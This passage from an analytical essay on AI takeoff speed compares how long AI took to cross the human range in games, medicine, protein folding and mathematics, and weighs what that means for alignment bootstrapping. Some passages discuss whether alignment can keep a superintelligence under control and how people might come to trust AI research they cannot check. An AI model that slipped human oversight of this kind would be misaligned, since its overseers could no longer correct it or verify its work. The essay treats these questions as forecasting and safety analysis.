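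Still, the new forecast is hard to reconcile with a slow takeoff as Christiano defined it in 2018, which requires world output to double over four years before it first doubles in one. Output is not yet growing at anything like the rate needed for a four-year doubling, and there would be no time for one if superintelligence arrived within a year and transformed the economy soon afterwards. The forecast could fit his definition only if superintelligence took several years to show up in world output. Christiano may have been right that progress would be continuous but wrong that people would have years to adapt.

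Other forecasters are less sure that the end of the curve is so near. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) asked Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo how likely AI was to surpass every human expert before 2029 through an intelligence explosion, a rapid process in which AI speeds up its own improvement. Erdil said about 20% and Kokotajlo more than 50%. Erdil's median date for automating all work is 2040, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027.

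Christiano wants developers to pause work on better training methods until they can keep their models and research secrets from being stolen. He fears that without that security, they could not safely slow down even if they saw their systems going wrong. He doesn't think any single current approach to alignment has a better than even chance of keeping a superintelligence under control. According to Patel, the remaining hope is alignment bootstrapping, in which AIs work out a solution during the intelligence explosion. In Christiano's faster scenario, people would have less than a year for this, compared with four years in OpenAI's original plan.

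## How long AI took to cross the human range in past domains

Programs have crossed all or most of the human range in several domains, usually over decades. AI Impacts, which found that chess programs took 49 years to cross it, has published similar histories of a few other domains. For each one, its researchers looked for the year a program first did about as well as a human beginner and the year one first matched or beat the best people they could find figures for.

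| Domain | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Above the best human rating, 2006 | 49 |
| English draughts | Beginner, about 1956 | About level with the world champion, 1994 | About 38 |
| Go | Beginner, by 1987 | Above the best human, 2017 | More than 30 |
| StarCraft | Beginner, 1998 | Strong professional, 2018 | About 21 |
| Diabetic retinopathy | Just below specialists, 1996 | Level with specialists, 2016 | 20 |
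| Image classification | Untrained person, 2012 | One trained person, 2015 | 3 |

Only the figures for chess and Go cover the range from a beginner to beyond the best human. The others start above beginner level or stop before AI surpasses the best human, and some of the dates are little better than guesses.

In draughts, the start date comes from a program that IBM showed on television in 1956. It is unclear how well the program played, although a later history of draughts programs says it easily beat novices. By 1962 a version had beaten a man who later became champion of Connecticut. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* therefore puts the crossing time at 33 years or more. The crossing ends in 1994, when the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, before he withdrew because of cancer.

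*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies on informed guesses about early programs, which had no ratings because they rarely played in tournaments. They were better than beginners by 1987 but could have reached that level at any time after the first one was written in 1968, so AI took between 30 and 49 years to cross the human range.

The StarCraft figure is probably too short. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) takes its start date from conversations with people who write programs for the original game. Its end date is December 2018, when DeepMind's AlphaStar beat the professional MaNa 5–0 at the sequel, StarCraft II. MaNa had finished about 13th in that year's championship standings. Ten months later AlphaStar could beat 99.8% of human players, according to Fortune's *Artificial intelligence can now beat nearly everyone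 at video game Starcraft 2* (2019), so it still hadn't passed the very best.

### The shortest and the strangest of the crossing times

Image classification is the one domain in the table where AI crossed the human range quickly. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and in its yearly contest a program gets five guesses at which of 1,000 categories a photograph belongs to. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) set the bottom of the range by having five people try the task. The median person was wrong 19% of the time. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet was wrong 15.3% of the time. By 2015 a later network was wrong 4.5% of the time, slightly better than the 5.1% of a person who had studied the categories and practised on a few hundred images.

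That person labelled only 1,500 images, so their true error rate could be from about 4% to 6%. Nobody practises this task for years, so we don't know how well a talented person could do with that much practice. If the best possible human is much better, AI took longer than three years to cross the human range. Much of the task also depends on knowing the categories. According to *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, people mostly went wrong on fine distinctions, such as between kinds of dog, or failed to think of a category because they didn't know it existed. A network has seen every label many times, so it doesn't miss categories for that reason.

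Doctors diagnose diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* averages the results of 14 specialists, who caught 82% of cases and correctly cleared 95% of healthy eyes. A program from 1996 was already close to the specialists, catching 88% of cases but clearing only 84% of healthy eyes. In late 2016 a Google program caught 97.5% of cases and cleared 93.4% of healthy eyes, performing about as well as the eight specialists Google compared it with.

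The dates of these programs are twenty years apart, though Johnson gives the gap as about ten. Progress was also very uneven. One program from 2013 caught 97% of cases but cleared only 59% of healthy eyes, which is arguably worse than the 1996 result, though the tests used different photographs. So programs seem to have stayed near specialist level for about two decades and then improved a lot at once.

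Poker isn't in AI Impacts' table, but *AI Performance on Human Tasks* traces the history of limit hold 'em, a form of the game with fixed bet sizes. The program Loki played better than the average person in 1997, and Polaris, a program from 2007, beat a team of six professionals. Getting from above average to professional level therefore took about ten years. Cepheus became unbeatable in 2015, 18 years after Loki, but that is a higher standard than matching the best human.

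These long crossing times are hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's scale of intelligence, which puts the village idiot and Einstein almost side by side. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) says its author found the scale convincing, and used Go to support it, before seeing the record compiled by Katja Grace of AI Impacts. Grace's explanation is that harmful mutations make some brains work worse than others. Breaking a random part can make a machine much worse, but this doesn't mean that the machine was easy to build or that adding a random part would improve it. People with nearly identical brains can therefore differ in ability by an amount that takes engineers decades to cover. The essay accepts the record but finds that the explanation leaves too much out, since a mouse still seems much further from an average person than an average person is from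 Einstein.

### One year or thirty in Go

MIRI claims that within a year, Go programs went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the best. The dates of AlphaGo's matches mostly support this.

| Date | Opponent | Result | Rating of that version of AlphaGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | Fan Hui, European champion | 5–0 | 3,144 |
| March 2016 | Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles | 4–1 | 3,739 |
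| January 2017 | Top professionals, online | 60–0 | 4,858 |
| May 2017 | Ke Jie, world number one | 3–0 | 4,858 |

Before October 2015, the strongest Go programs played like strong amateurs. That month AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional on a scale that goes up to 9. *AlphaGo* (Silver and Hassabis, 2016) describes this as the first time a program had beaten a professional. Five months later AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, though Lee won one of the five games (Sixth Tone, 2017). If "never losing" means not losing a single game, the date moves to January 2017, 15 months after the Fan Hui match, when the version called Master won all 60 of its online games. AlphaGo beat Ke Jie 19 months after the Fan Hui match, in what Hong Kong Free Press (2017) reported as its last contest against people. "Within a year" is a fair summary of these dates.

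The ratings come from *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues. They are based on games the programs played against one another at five seconds a move, so they compare versions of AlphaGo and are not human ratings. By these ratings, the version that beat Fan Hui would be expected to score only about three points in a hundred games against the version that beat Lee Sedol.

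Winning three games doesn't prove that AlphaGo was better than Ke Jie, so Grace uses a later result. In October 2017 a new version, AlphaGo Zero, won 89 of 100 games against the version that had played Ke Jie. Under the Elo system the odds multiply, so if the older version could win even 11% of its games against Ke Jie, the new one would win at least half. The older version almost certainly could, because with only an 11% chance in each game, it would have won all three about once in 750 attempts.

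MIRI adds that AlphaGo Zero went from no knowledge of Go to playing better than any human in three days of self-play. Those three days were a single training run that followed almost fifty years of work on Go programs, so they can't be compared with the crossing times in the first table.

AlphaGo never lost a match, but *Beyond the Board* reports that amateurs have beaten later, supposedly superhuman Go programs by playing particular patterns that the programs handle badly.

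Grace's thirty years and MIRI's one year are both right, because they measure different spans. A beginner at Go works up through 30 kyu ranks and then seven amateur dan ranks. Above these are nine professional ranks. As a rule of thumb, each amateur rank is worth one handicap stone, a free move at the start of the game, while all nine professional ranks together are worth about three, so the full range is about 40 stones.

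Counting only how good people would be after full training avoids the choice between beginners and professionals. Most people who play Go badly have not practised, so their play is weak evidence of how hard the game is for a human brain. A rough guess is that the median person could reach a few amateur dan with enough practice, which would leave about ten stones between an unusually weak trained player and the best in the world. If programs had climbed all 40 stones at a steady pace in 30 years, they would have crossed those ten in about seven and a half years.

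| Span in Go | Width | Time at a steady pace |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner to best human | 40 stones | 30 years |
| Weak but fully trained player to best human | 10 stones | 7.5 years |
| Weakest professional to best human | 3 stones | 2.3 years |

At their earlier rate of progress, Go programs would have crossed the professional span in 2.3 years, but they took between 5 and 19 months. AlphaGo was a real jump, but most of the difference between a crossing time of thirty years and one of a single year comes from which span of human skill is measured.

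### The span that matters for replacing a researcher

Nobody would hire an untrained person to do alignment research, so the thirty-year figure isn't much use for judging how long a near-human period in research would last. But the professional span in Go is too narrow, because Go associations admit very few new professionals each year and even the weakest is better than nearly everyone who has ever played seriously. Research employs far more people, and they vary more in ability. OpenAI's plan needed large numbers of roughly human-level researchers, and a copy of an ordinary one would have been useful. The best comparison is probably the ten-stone span of fully trained people.

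If only work at Carlsmith's higher milestone is good enough, the relevant period is the time AI takes to go from the level of top experts to producing work that people can't check. None of these histories gives the length of that period.

Even when the span is limited to professionals, AI crossed it unusually fast in Go. Chess programs took 14 or 23 years to cross the same span, depending on the end point. Retinopathy programs took twenty years to go from just below specialists to matching them. The case most like Go is no-limit poker, in which players can bet as much as they like. In 2015 the program Claudico finished slightly behind its human opponents, and in 2017 its successor, Libratus, beat four professionals by a wide margin. MIRI's claim that AI spends "little or no time" at the level of top professionals therefore fits at most two of these four domains. Even two years, as in poker,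 would not be "little time" to someone planning to use near-human AI researchers.

The top of the human range can also rise while AI is approaching it, because people learn from the programs. *AlphaGo's next move* (Hassabis and Silver, 2017) describes Ke Jie opening his first game against AlphaGo with a corner move that AlphaGo often played but human players rarely did. AI Impacts suspects that the highest human chess rating would be lower if chess programs didn't exist. This doesn't change the crossing time for chess, because Magnus Carlsen's record is only 31 points above Kasparov's and the program Rybka was rated above both by 2006. The effect could matter more in research, if working with AI makes people better at checking its output.

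### Protein structure prediction

MIRI's other example is predicting a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. DeepMind entered its programs AlphaFold and AlphaFold 2 in CASP, a contest held every two years. Teams try to predict protein shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. The main score is roughly the percentage of amino acids that a prediction places close to their measured positions. The organizers regard a score of about 90 as comparable with a laboratory measurement.

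AlphaFold won the CASP13 protein structure prediction contest in 2018. Its median score on the hardest proteins was 58.9, against 52.5 for the next best team. At CASP14 in 2020, AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 87.0 on the hardest proteins and 92.4 on all proteins, and many biologists considered the problem largely solved.

It is hard to say what human range AlphaFold crossed. Hardly anyone can look at a sequence of several hundred amino acids and work out unaided where each one sits in the folded protein. The other teams at CASP also used programs, so AlphaFold beat their software, not their own skill at predicting shapes. It approached the accuracy of laboratory measurements, which people make with X-rays and electron microscopes. That scale has no beginner's or champion's level between which to measure a crossing time.

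CASP also couldn't have shown AI far surpassing the laboratory standard. A prediction scores 100 when it perfectly matches the laboratory measurement, so a program more accurate than the measurement would lose points. In August 2025 MIRI wrote of AI "vastly surpassing" human abilities in board games and protein structure prediction. It has since dropped the word "vastly", which was the right correction, at least for proteins.

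### Faster and cheaper at the same standard

AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's structure in minutes or hours, while measuring one in a laboratory can take months or years. By 2022 DeepMind had published predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, about a thousand times as many as laboratories had measured.

This supports a MIRI researcher's reply in the 2025 dispute that a system beats people on cost, speed and stamina as soon as it meets the standard a job requires. On this view, the slow improvement before that point doesn't matter, because nobody would have used the system then.

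In other domains, these advantages arrived later than the ability. The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was the first program to beat a professional Go player. It ran on 176 graphics chips with a combined power rating of over 40,000 watts (Silver and Hassabis 2017, *AlphaGo Zero*), while a human brain uses about 20 watts. Two years later, the AlphaGo Zero program needed only four specialized chips.

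Progress in medicine was even slower. Google's program matched eye specialists in 2016, but American regulators didn't clear a program for diabetic retinopathy until 2018, according to Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*. In Thai clinics, a program did as well as specialists but rejected 8% to 39% of the photographs as too poor to use, partly because of bad lighting. A program can run all day, but somebody still has to examine the patients whose photographs it rejects.

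StarCraft shows how hard it can be to separate speed from ability. After AlphaStar's first wins, many observers complained that it had won by controlling the game faster and more accurately than any human could. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, thought they were mostly right. A program can evidently beat professionals without a better strategy. Similarly, a company with a million fast AI researchers might get far ahead of its competitors even if none of the AIs had better ideas than a good human.

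The reply therefore shows that people can abruptly lose their jobs to a system that is no better than they are, provided that the job has a fixed standard and the system is cheap. But it doesn't show that the quality of AI's work leaves the human range quickly, and quality determines whether people can follow the work and find its mistakes. Fast, cheap research of human quality would suit alignment bootstrapping, although if AI can write a thousand papers in the time people take to read one, they will have to check a small sample and trust the rest.

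Research also rarely has a fixed standard, unlike judging whether a photograph contains a dog. An alignment result can be slightly useful, very useful or subtly wrong, and an AI could take a long time to get from slightly useful results to very useful ones.

### How the choice of domains affects the figures

The evidence on both sides comes from a small and unusual set of domains. AI Impacts' *Range of human performance* lists five cases of AI crossing the human range, four of them in games. Unlike most kinds of work, games have ratings, rules and human champions willing to play a machine in public.

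People also tend to compare themselves with computers only where both have a chance. A reader of the Slate Star Codex essay pointed out that nobody holds contests between humans and computers at compiling spreadsheets or charming voters. Computers passed people at arithmetic almost as soon as they existed, and leaving out such skills makes AI look slower than it has been. Leaving out skills at which AI has improved for decades without reaching the top of the human range makes it look faster.

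The crossing times in AI Impacts' table seem to get shorter, from 49 years for a start in 1957 to 3 years for a start in 2012. They would tend to do so even if progress had not sped up, because AI Impacts compiled most of these histories in 2020. AI could take 63 years to cross the human range in a domain where it reached beginner level in 1957 and the domain would still appear in the table, but it had to cross within eight years if it reached that level in 2012. Progress may well have sped up, though, since computers are much faster now and far more people work on AI.

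Another gap affects MIRI's claim more directly. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* found that researchers often test programs only against experts, as they almost always did in poker. Newspapers report when a program overtakes the champions, but often nobody records when programs passed beginners or average players. This makes short periods near the top much easier to find than the long periods of improvement before them.

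## Whether games learned by self-play are a fair comparison for research

The fastest example the pessimists give is a program that went from random moves to superhuman Go in three days of self-play. In a 2021 conversation with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano accepted that if AI got better at improving AI the way AlphaZero got better at games, "it would happen extremely fast". He didn't expect research to work that way, and whether he is right depends partly on how these programs learned.

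### How AlphaGo Zero learned

AlphaGo Zero consists of a neural network and a search program. For any position, the network gives a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. It starts with random settings, so at first both are worthless. Training repeats four steps:

1. The network proposes moves for the current position.
2. A tree search improves on the proposals. It follows possible continuations, 1,600 for each move in the three-day run, and uses the network to judge where they lead. The program then plays a move that the search favours.
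3. When the game ends, the rules decide who won, and that result becomes the label for every position in the game.
4. The network trains on these positions until its probabilities are closer to the search's choices and its estimates are closer to the actual results. The improved network then starts new games.

The search divides its 1,600 tries between moves. Each try goes to the move with the highest *Q* + *U*. *Q* is the move's average result so far, and *U* is proportional to *P*/(1 + *N*), where *P* is the network's probability for the move and *N* is the number of earlier tries. Suppose the network gives one move 40% and another 10%. After seven tries of the first move and none of the second, *P*/(1 + *N*) is 0.05 for the first and 0.1 for the second. The search then switches to the second move unless the first has done clearly better. This lets the program discover good moves that the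 network underrates.

The loop works because looking ahead makes even a bad player stronger. The network learns to predict immediately what the search took 1,600 tries to find, and the next search uses the improved network. Silver and Hassabis point out that the program always has an equally strong opponent to learn from.

In three days, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself. A person playing ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play that many. Silver and colleagues found that after three hours it captured stones greedily, as human beginners do, and that after 19 hours it had learned the fundamentals of territory and influence. After the full three days, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. The researchers also trained a similar network on human games. That network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but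 the self-taught program was beating it within a day.

A second run of 40 days reached a Go rating of 5,185, more than 1,500 points above the best humans according to *truth from zero* (2017). A player that far behind could expect to win about one game in 5,600. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that DeepMind's AlphaZero, a more general version of the Go program, also became superhuman at chess and at shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, within 24 hours.

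### What Go provides and research lacks

A computer can simulate Go perfectly, because the game follows the same rules as on a real board. In machine-learning research, the nearest equivalent to a game is an experiment. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. Running that many experiments in the same time would require 68,000 machines if each experiment took an hour on one machine, and 1.6 million if each took a day. Some of the experiments that matter most for alignment involve training a large model and seeing how it behaves, which takes far more computing than one machine can do in a day.

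Scoring a finished game is also exact and costs almost nothing. The score can mislabel individual moves, since a good move in a lost game is counted as bad, but these errors average out over millions of games. Noise in experiments can average out too, but every repetition costs money. Suppose a new training method beats the old one by half a standard deviation of the results between runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual significance level, researchers would have to run each method about 63 times.

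Self-play also provides an endless supply of new games against an opponent of the right strength. The result of an even game carries one bit of information, while the result of a game that the program has a 99.9% chance of winning carries about a hundredth of a bit. A beginner who played only Lee Sedol would lose every time and learn almost nothing from the results. Researchers, by contrast, have to find their own questions, which must be hard enough to be worth asking but not too hard to answer.

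No automatic score measures the value of a research question, whereas the aim in Go is always to win. A researcher can spend a year answering a question correctly and then find that the answer doesn't matter.

### How far ahead of trend Go programs were

Christiano estimated the jump in Go in Elo points, a scale on which a 200-point lead means winning about 76% of games. By his figures, Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year, and DeepMind's best system was about 3,200 points above the programs of 2012. That gain would have taken 16 years at the old rate but took about five, which put Go programs about 11 years ahead of the earlier trend.

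He then made two corrections, because at least two of the years came from using more computing power during play and because self-play ratings tend to exaggerate differences at the top. This suggested seven to nine years, but he later said his best guess, all things considered, was about ten. Earlier the same day he had said five or six.

The lower estimate came from counting in handicap stones, and Yudkowsky objected to the unit. He suspected that somebody had searched in hindsight for a measure that made the jump look predictable, and asked what progress in chess would look like in pawn handicaps. Christiano answered that he was using "stone" to mean a fixed number of Elo points, about 230, and that his graph of earlier progress dated from 2014, before AlphaGo. Yudkowsky accepted the explanation of the unit, but doubted that the older programs had been as good as strong amateurs, except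 perhaps in games with special time limits. If he was right, the jump was even bigger than Christiano thought.

On Christiano's figures, Go programs improved a little over three times as fast as before, averaged over the five years. If AI's research ability improved faster by the same factor, a near-human period of four years at the old pace would last about 15 months.

Christiano attributed the jump to how little anyone had invested in Go before DeepMind. Chess is a good test of this explanation, because programmers had worked on it for decades. AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, the champion chess program, winning 28 and drawing 72. That is 64% of the points, which corresponds to a lead of only 100 Elo points. On DeepMind's chart for Go, AlphaGo Zero is more than 3,000 points above Crazy Stone, a leading program from before AlphaGo. Frequent draws make gaps between strong chess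 programs look smaller, but they can hardly account for a difference this large. The same method therefore produced a much larger jump in the game that had received less work, as we would expect if Christiano is right. Far more effort now goes into AI research than ever went into chess programming.

### Mathematics from 2024 to 2026

The best recent evidence for the pessimists' comparison comes from mathematics, where the reward can depend on whether a proof passes an automatic check. Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians can write proofs precisely enough for a computer to check every step. The computer accepts or rejects the proof, and a failed attempt uses only computing time.

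| Date | Result | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Silver-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad | Google DeepMind |
| July 2025 | Gold-medal standard | OpenAI and Google, separately |
| May 2026 | Disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture | OpenAI |
| July 2026 | Full marks at the Olympiad | Huawei and Xiaohongshu, separately |
| September 2026 | Solution of the Navier–Stokes problem | OpenAI |
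| October 2026 | Proof of the Unique Games Conjecture | OpenAI |
| 20 November 2026 | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | An Anthropic mathematician with Claude |
| 23 November 2026 | Proofs of VP ≠ VNP | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately |

AlphaProof, the system behind most of the 2024 result, is closely related to AlphaZero. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how it searches for the next step of a proof, with Lean in place of the rules of Go. It trained on millions of problems that software had translated into Lean. For the hardest Olympiad problems, it also generated millions of variations and trained on those, which is about as close as mathematics comes to the opponent of the right strength that self-play provides.

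Two years ago few people expected AI to progress so quickly from school math contests to the most famous open problems. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, GPT-5 had only found solutions already in the literature. Seven months later an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane.

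The Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each, is whether the standard equations for fluids can break down. OpenAI's system proved that they can. In October OpenAI released hundreds of further results. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) puts the number at 372, and *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) puts it at 706. OpenAI's model had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (The Express Tribune, 2026), so it succeeded on between 9% and 18% of them. OpenAI reported in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that an average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

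One of those results was the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximations is intractable. The Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers dates from 1859. VP ≠ VNP means that computing the permanent, a particular function of a table of numbers, takes more than polynomially many additions and multiplications. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) compares the two proofs. For a table with *n* rows, Anthropic's lower bound grows roughly like exp((log *n*)^(4/3)), and OpenAI's has 5/4 in place of 4/3. Two companies reached the same result on the same day with different bounds, so the ability isn't limited to one unusual system.

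AI went from its first fairly famous open problem to the most famous one in exactly six months. Go programs took about as long, between 5 and 19 months, to go from beating a professional to beating the best player. The comparison is loose because famous problems aren't ranked on a rating scale. Starting from the Olympiad silver, which is already far above a beginner's level, AI took 28 months to reach the most famous problem. But the record supports MIRI's claim that AI can pass quickly through the top of the human range, and it comes from a field that resembles research much more than Go does.

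It is less clear that AI is far beyond the best mathematicians. Williams reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis without AI and shared it with colleagues months before Anthropic's announcement. Mathematicians are still working through the draft. If it holds up, a person matched AI's most famous result, though nobody has matched the hundreds of other results that came out within weeks.

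Most forecasters didn't expect this, even though they had a new result to look at every month or two. Skilled forecasters gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the million-dollar problems by the end of 2026, and the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might arrive in 2050. In August Claude proved that at least 67.2% of the relevant zeros obey the hypothesis, up from the previous bound of 41.6%. Anthropic said at the time that it didn't expect the techniques to lead to a full proof. It may have been right about those techniques, but a proof came within three months.

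Yudkowsky called the Riemann hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Williams thinks he may be right, but also considers that this kind of intelligence may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, so that AI could solve the hardest problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. The model that disproved Erdős's conjecture was general-purpose, which is some reason to expect its abilities to carry over. How far such abilities carry over to research depends partly on how a model acquired them.

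### Learning from rewards and learning from people

AlphaGo Zero learned nothing from people except the rules, whereas mathematical AI started with a great deal of human mathematics. Claude's August result built on decades of earlier research, and OpenAI's agents could consult a stored copy of the internet while working on Navier–Stokes. People also steered some of the searches. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic mathematician, guided the work from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might combine, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

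But human text can't explain most of the recent progress. Language models had already been trained on a large amount of mathematics by 2024. Even then, primary-school problems were still a standard test of new models, as Noam Brown of OpenAI recalls in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. Since then companies have added much more training with rewards and let models think for longer. Sheryl Hsu, who worked on OpenAI's gold-medal model, said in Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025) that going from minutes of thinking to hours gave "surprising gains". Larger models and better text probably helped too, and OpenAI and Anthropic have not said how much each factor contributed.

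The rewards weren't always exact, either. OpenAI's gold-medal model wrote its proofs in ordinary language, and three former Olympiad medallists graded them. The team had trained it on hard-to-verify tasks without using a formal proof checker. Hsu said earlier reasoning models did best on problems with one correct answer, and that her team had found ways to grade work that doesn't consist of a single answer.

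OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) also describes a search whose steps couldn't all be scored automatically. About 10,000 agents worked in the group that found the proof, and OpenAI's staff collected the best ideas from different groups and passed them on. The agents reached a solution about 88 hours after the first one started. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean and checking it. Lean confirmed the result but, by this account, didn't guide the search. OpenAI hasn't said whether it used Lean in training the agents.

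This weakens the argument that AI will be slow at research because research has no exact score. A reward based on judgement was enough to produce long, correct arguments in mathematics. But mathematics is an easy subject to judge. Alex Wei, another member of the gold-medal team, chose it partly because people can agree on whether a proof is correct more easily than they can about a poem. Alignment researchers often disagree about whether a result is good, so the UK AI Security Institute's warning about training AI on mistaken human judgements applies much more to alignment research than to mathematics.

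### Which parts of research resemble a game

Some research tasks share nearly all the features that made Go easy for AI. When the task is to prove a stated theorem, make a program run faster or improve a benchmark result, a computer can score each attempt, and AI can try as many times as needed. Evidence from mathematics suggests that AI could go from professional level to beyond the best humans at such tasks within about a year.

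A score that is easy to compute can still measure the wrong thing. In Anthropic's experiment with automated alignment researchers, copies of Claude far outscored people on a task that was only partly about alignment, but their best method brought no significant improvement on a production model.

The comparison is weaker for experiments on large models. These often produce a numerical result, but they are slow and expensive, and the result is noisy. Better researchers can waste fewer experiments and may learn more from small ones, but they can't shorten a three-month training run to an afternoon. Three days of Go on a perfect simulator is a poor guide to progress here, which will depend on computing power as well as on how clever the AI is.

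Choosing what to work on and understanding the answer are the parts of research that least resemble a game. Tao has said that people prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because solving them should require a new type of mathematics or an unexpected connection between fields. Checking a proof in Lean doesn't show whether it contains either. Alpöge released 17 million lines of code without a readable proof. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that an attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

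The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for many years, could not read OpenAI's proof without help from AI. The proof uses a strange new construction and cites earlier work without explaining why that work applies. Aaronson, who is married to Moshkovitz, wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that people might need years to understand the new solutions. By then he assumed that any proof from OpenAI or Anthropic was correct unless he heard otherwise.

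Mathematicians can wait to understand a proof that Lean has checked, because it is correct even if nobody understands it. Alignment researchers could use such a proof only if they had first defined exactly what it means for an AI to be safe. If the definition left something out, Lean would accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. Writing the definition is conceptual work, and people would have to understand the definition themselves before they could rely on the proof.

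Researchers also can't always try again. If all 10,000 agents in the Navier–Stokes group had worked for the full 88 hours, they would have done about a hundred years of work in total. Their failed attempts did no harm. AI may therefore soon be able to do the century of research that Yudkowsky mentioned, but the unlimited retries he mentioned are possible only on systems too weak to do serious damage.

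## Whether the broad progress of language models shows a slow crossing

Unlike AlphaGo Zero, a language model is first trained on an enormous amount of human writing. Many critics of the pessimists think this is why language models have improved at so many things at once, and why, six years after GPT-3 appeared, people can still compare the models' work with their own.

### What a model learns by predicting text

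A language model reads text one token (a word or part of one) at a time and gives a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave the actual next token. The loss is zero for a certain and correct prediction and grows as *p* shrinks. Training adjusts the network to lower the average loss. The same network predicts court judgments, chemistry papers and recipes, so an adjustment that helps it follow an argument in one kind of text often helps in the others. Many skills can therefore improve together without separate training.

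The alignment researcher Quintin Pope built on this in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023). He thinks powerful thinking comes mostly from simple learning processes applied to complex data. The transformer, the network design behind language models, also learned to recognize images and process audio with almost no changes, so a model's abilities depend mainly on its training data. That data is mostly human text, so Pope expects AI to be more like people than the huge variety of possible minds would suggest. He called progress since GPT-3 fast but smooth, and did not expect AI to jump suddenly from being better than people at only some tasks to being better at all of them.

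Training on human text might also keep a model near human level. That text contains a lot of ordinarily competent work and less expert work, and a model that could already write as well as the best authors would have no better examples to learn from.

Yudkowsky rejected this last idea in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), because predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. Someone who publishes a list of large numbers, each followed by its two prime factors, only has to choose the primes and multiply them. A model that reads the product first has to factor it to predict the primes. Similarly, scientists write down a result after months of experiments, while a model has to predict it from the preceding text. Better predictions keep lowering the loss even after the model has become as clever as the people who wrote the text, so training on human writing does not limit a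 model to human ability.

He is right about the training, but a model that predicts people superhumanly well won't necessarily do superhuman work. If someone asks it to continue a chess game between two players rated 1500, the most accurate continuation is more 1500-level chess. It can do somewhat better by always choosing the most common move. If 40% of players find the best move in a position and the others scatter among many weaker ones, the model would find the best move every time, and so would play better than the people it learned from. But where most people make the same mistake, the model would make it too.

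Progress past the best human authors could still be slow, because some of what is left to predict is close to random, and some, like the prime factors, may be too hard to be worth learning.

### What training with rewards changes

Reinforcement learning doesn't need a human example. The model attempts a task many times, a program or a judge scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. This is how a language model can become better than its sources at subjects like mathematics, where AI went well beyond the published proofs in 2026.

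Training with rewards works only if the model sometimes succeeds. If one attempt in 100 succeeds, a batch of 100 has a 63% chance of containing at least one success to learn from. If one in a million succeeds, the chance is 0.01%. Rewards therefore extend a model's abilities from what it can nearly do already, starting with abilities that come largely from human text. This is a reason to expect progress without large jumps, though it can still be quick.

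Reinforcement learning also weakens the link between skills. Predicting text improves models at everything people write about, while reinforcement learning mostly improves skills that someone can score well. Designing a new AI evaluation has no such score. When METR asked models to do it, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. But the weaker skills are improving too. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were clearly below it.

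### Four measures of pace

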